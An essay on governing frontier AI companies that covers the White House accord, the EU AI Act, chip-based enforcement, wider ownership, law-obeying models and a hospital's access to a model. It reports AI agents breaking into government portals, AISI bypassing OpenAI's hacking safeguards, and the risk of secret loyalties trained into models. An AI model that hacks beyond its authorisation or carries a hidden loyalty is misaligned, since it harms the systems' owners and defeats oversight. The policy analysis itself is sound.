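Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

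Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. A board could withhold its auditor's unfavorable findings from the public and still comply.

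On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed minimum standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, whose list of obligations it describes as really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites".

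Recent incidents support the case for reporting to someone outside the company. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. In another case he describes, a duty to report would not have been enough, because OpenAI had not noticed that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report such incidents.

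Governments have much stronger powers under some laws than under the accord.

| Instrument | What a public body can compel | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| US executive order on previews | Nothing, since companies volunteer | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Documents, access for testing, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
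| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours, fines | Signed in December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal suspension bill | A halt to development, release or internal use | Proposed, as of August 2026 |

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 36 minutes over the same period, so a fine of that size would matter mainly for the publicity.

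Both laws are much better at restraining a company that releases too much than at helping a customer the company turns away. The EU AI Act lets the Commission make a company withdraw a dangerous model, but it doesn't let the Commission make a company sell a model to a particular customer, such as a hospital. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a company that kept its best model for its own use could avoid much of the law.

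A bill in the US Congress would fill that gap by letting the government suspend even the internal use of frontier models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. A power to suspend internal use would be the most direct protection against a company that kept its best model for itself. But a president could also use it to punish a disobedient supplier, so a court would need to be able to review a suspension within days.

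Even a strict law achieves little if auditors see only what the company chooses to show them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AISI took six hours to get past all of OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Asawa and Gonzalez see a general pattern in which the companies decide who examines a model, when, and how much of the result becomes public. They add that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies, so regulators must rely on advice from those they regulate. Governments do have some knowledge of their own, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that no private company can replicate the US government's access to classified intelligence.

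Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes using the supply of chips to enforce rules on companies that train frontier AI. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), companies would assess the risks before a frontier training run, secure the weights, report how they use their largest data centres, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval before release. A company that refused could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be being used for an undeclared run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing.

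Belfield's plan depends on a narrow supply chain. He notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each type of equipment under international nuclear controls has between six and 59. It also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing, since better algorithms could let a developer train a dangerous model below the threshold. And it would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled the chips, because a regulator could stop a company from developing models at all.

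Waiting for approval costs the owners money. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's argument that a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of it and a 90-day wait three-quarters. In his June order, Trump asks for about a month of access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Each company loses less if all its competitors have to wait too, because they all start selling later. The loss is greatest when foreign or open-weight developers don't have to wait.

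### Changing who owns or controls the company

Company trusts and foundations are supposed to restrain owners from within. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial company. The best test so far came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. A trust at another company could meet the same obstacle. Even a strong trust would answer to its own trustees rather than to the people the company turned away.

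The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that people and governments all over the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Rival states that owned shares would have a reason to protect the companies' property, and perhaps less reason to race against them. Bostrom considers the present arrangement a rough version of his model, which makes the model easier to adopt than a new international institution.

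Bostrom argues that his open investment model would also be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would share the benefits and everyone else would get nothing. Even if Americans shared equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

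The comparison is more convincing for profits than for power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000, and founders could hold those with the most votes. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, that 1 per cent would carry about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too. At Anthropic, however, the founders keep just over half the votes, whoever buys the other shares.

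The company in Bostrom's model still chooses its customers, its prices and the limits on use. In the version with a single company, governments might hold back its competitors and waive antitrust enforcement, which would strengthen the gatekeeper. The host government could still block dangerous products, but by promising not to take over the company, it would give up one of its strongest threats against an owner who tried to escape government control.

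Public ownership would put governments in charge instead. Schneier notes that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, although none has built a frontier model. Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier models at secure sites. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. Countries outside the alliance might dispute its legitimacy, since they would depend on its members' goodwill for access.

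Public ownership does not guarantee public control either. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after succeeding Franklin Roosevelt as president. A government project would also combine the best model with the armed forces, the same combination that makes an alliance between a head of government and an AI company so dangerous. Supporters of centralisation often answer that the United States has to beat China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that America can beat China at developing frontier AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state loses nothing at home by concentrating power. That is a good reason to avoid a single national project, but it is a weak argument for publishing a hacking model, since China could download it too.

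### Models that obey the law before their owner

Cotra's other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law over the company, and to adopt internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to train in a secret loyalty. An outside body would verify both. A model trained this way would refuse to help its owner steal from a rival or take over a government. The rule would need to cover military models too, because Forethought warns that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts his commands above the law.

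The companies' published rules for their models are the nearest existing example, but the companies write those rules and can change them. Models that obeyed the law instead would follow a standard the companies do not control. But laws need interpreting, and two US courts disagreed about whether the government's measures against Anthropic punished its speech. If officials had asked a model to help enforce those measures in March, the courts would not yet have ruled, so the model would have had to follow someone's reading of the law. That person, whether a regulator, a company lawyer or the president's counsel, would have gained the power that the owner lost.

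Laws can also be unjust, and a model that obeyed every valid law would help a repressive government persecute people. If its developers let it disobey unjust laws, they would again be choosing its values themselves. A narrower rule would forbid the model to help anyone violate the constitution or disobey a final court order. This would leave less room for interpretation and still cover most attempts to seize power.

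Hacking raises a more practical problem, because testing a hospital's network is lawful with the hospital's permission and a crime without it, although the request to the model may be word for word the same. The model would need reliable evidence of permission, so someone would still have to check identities. Obedience also lasts only while somebody protects the model's weights, because anyone with a copy can train it to behave differently. Law-obeying models therefore work best when few people hold the weights, which is the situation supporters of open models want to end.

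Verification is also demanding. If a model breaks the law in one of 100,000 relevant requests, an auditor needs about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Such tests can miss a hidden loyalty, so auditors would also need to examine the weights and training data. But giving more outsiders access to the weights increases the risk of theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the level of security likely to stop cybercrime groups or disloyal insiders.

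### What the hospital would get

The hospital's request would go to different people under each remedy.

| Remedy | Who decides | Grounds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-dealing duty | The owner | Whether the hospital meets published criteria | An independent body, then perhaps a court |
| Competition | Each owner separately, or nobody if the weights are open | Each owner's own policy | Another supplier |
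| Public rules and audits | A regulator decides on release, and the owner chooses customers | How dangerous the model is | The owner can go to court, but the hospital probably cannot |
| Wider ownership | The company | Profit and its stated mission | A shareholder vote or lawsuit |
| Joint public project | The member governments | Security and foreign policy | Diplomacy |
| Law-obeying model | The owner admits users, and the model judges each request | Whether the request is lawful | None, unless the law creates one |

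A fair-dealing duty looks best for the hospital, since only it would give the hospital a right to an answer from somebody independent. Wider ownership would give the hospital's government very little. According to Görgen, Anthropic sought a valuation above $2 trillion before its share sale. At that valuation, a 1 per cent stake would have cost at least $20 billion and carried about half a per cent of the votes. A lawsuit over the company's duty to the public would be cheaper, since Delaware law requires a stake of only $2 million in a listed company. But the courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so they would probably uphold a refusal to sell hacking tools abroad.

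The US government could override most of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the export order of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. An appeals body could have demanded reasons from Anthropic, but the company had none to pass on. A model trained to obey American law would have refused to serve the hospital, because the order was part of that law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Companies that follow this advice may turn the hospital away even without another order.

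Only a copy that the hospital or its government already held would have kept working, and today that means an open-weight model. A fair-dealing duty could protect the hospital from an order like the one in June only if the duty also bound the US government, for example by requiring officials to justify an export ban before an independent tribunal. Congress could pass such a law, but it has little electoral incentive to protect foreign hospitals, and American judges have traditionally given presidents wide latitude on national security.

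However, the hospital may only need someone to find the flaws in its software and help repair them, which a trusted organisation could do by running the model on its behalf. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI as well as monitor safeguards, and scanning hospitals' software would be one way to share those benefits. The agency would keep control of the model, so it could help thousands of hospitals without giving any of them a tool for attacking others. This would ease the conflict between spreading access and restricting it when the work is defensive, but not when researchers or companies need to use the model themselves.

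The agency would still have to decide whom to help first, and it would need a model, chips and permission from the governments that control them. The hospital would also have to give outsiders a detailed account of its weaknesses. A government that distrusts Washington might refuse to allow that unless the scan ran on machines inside the country and its own experts could watch. The model's owner might then object to sending the weights there.
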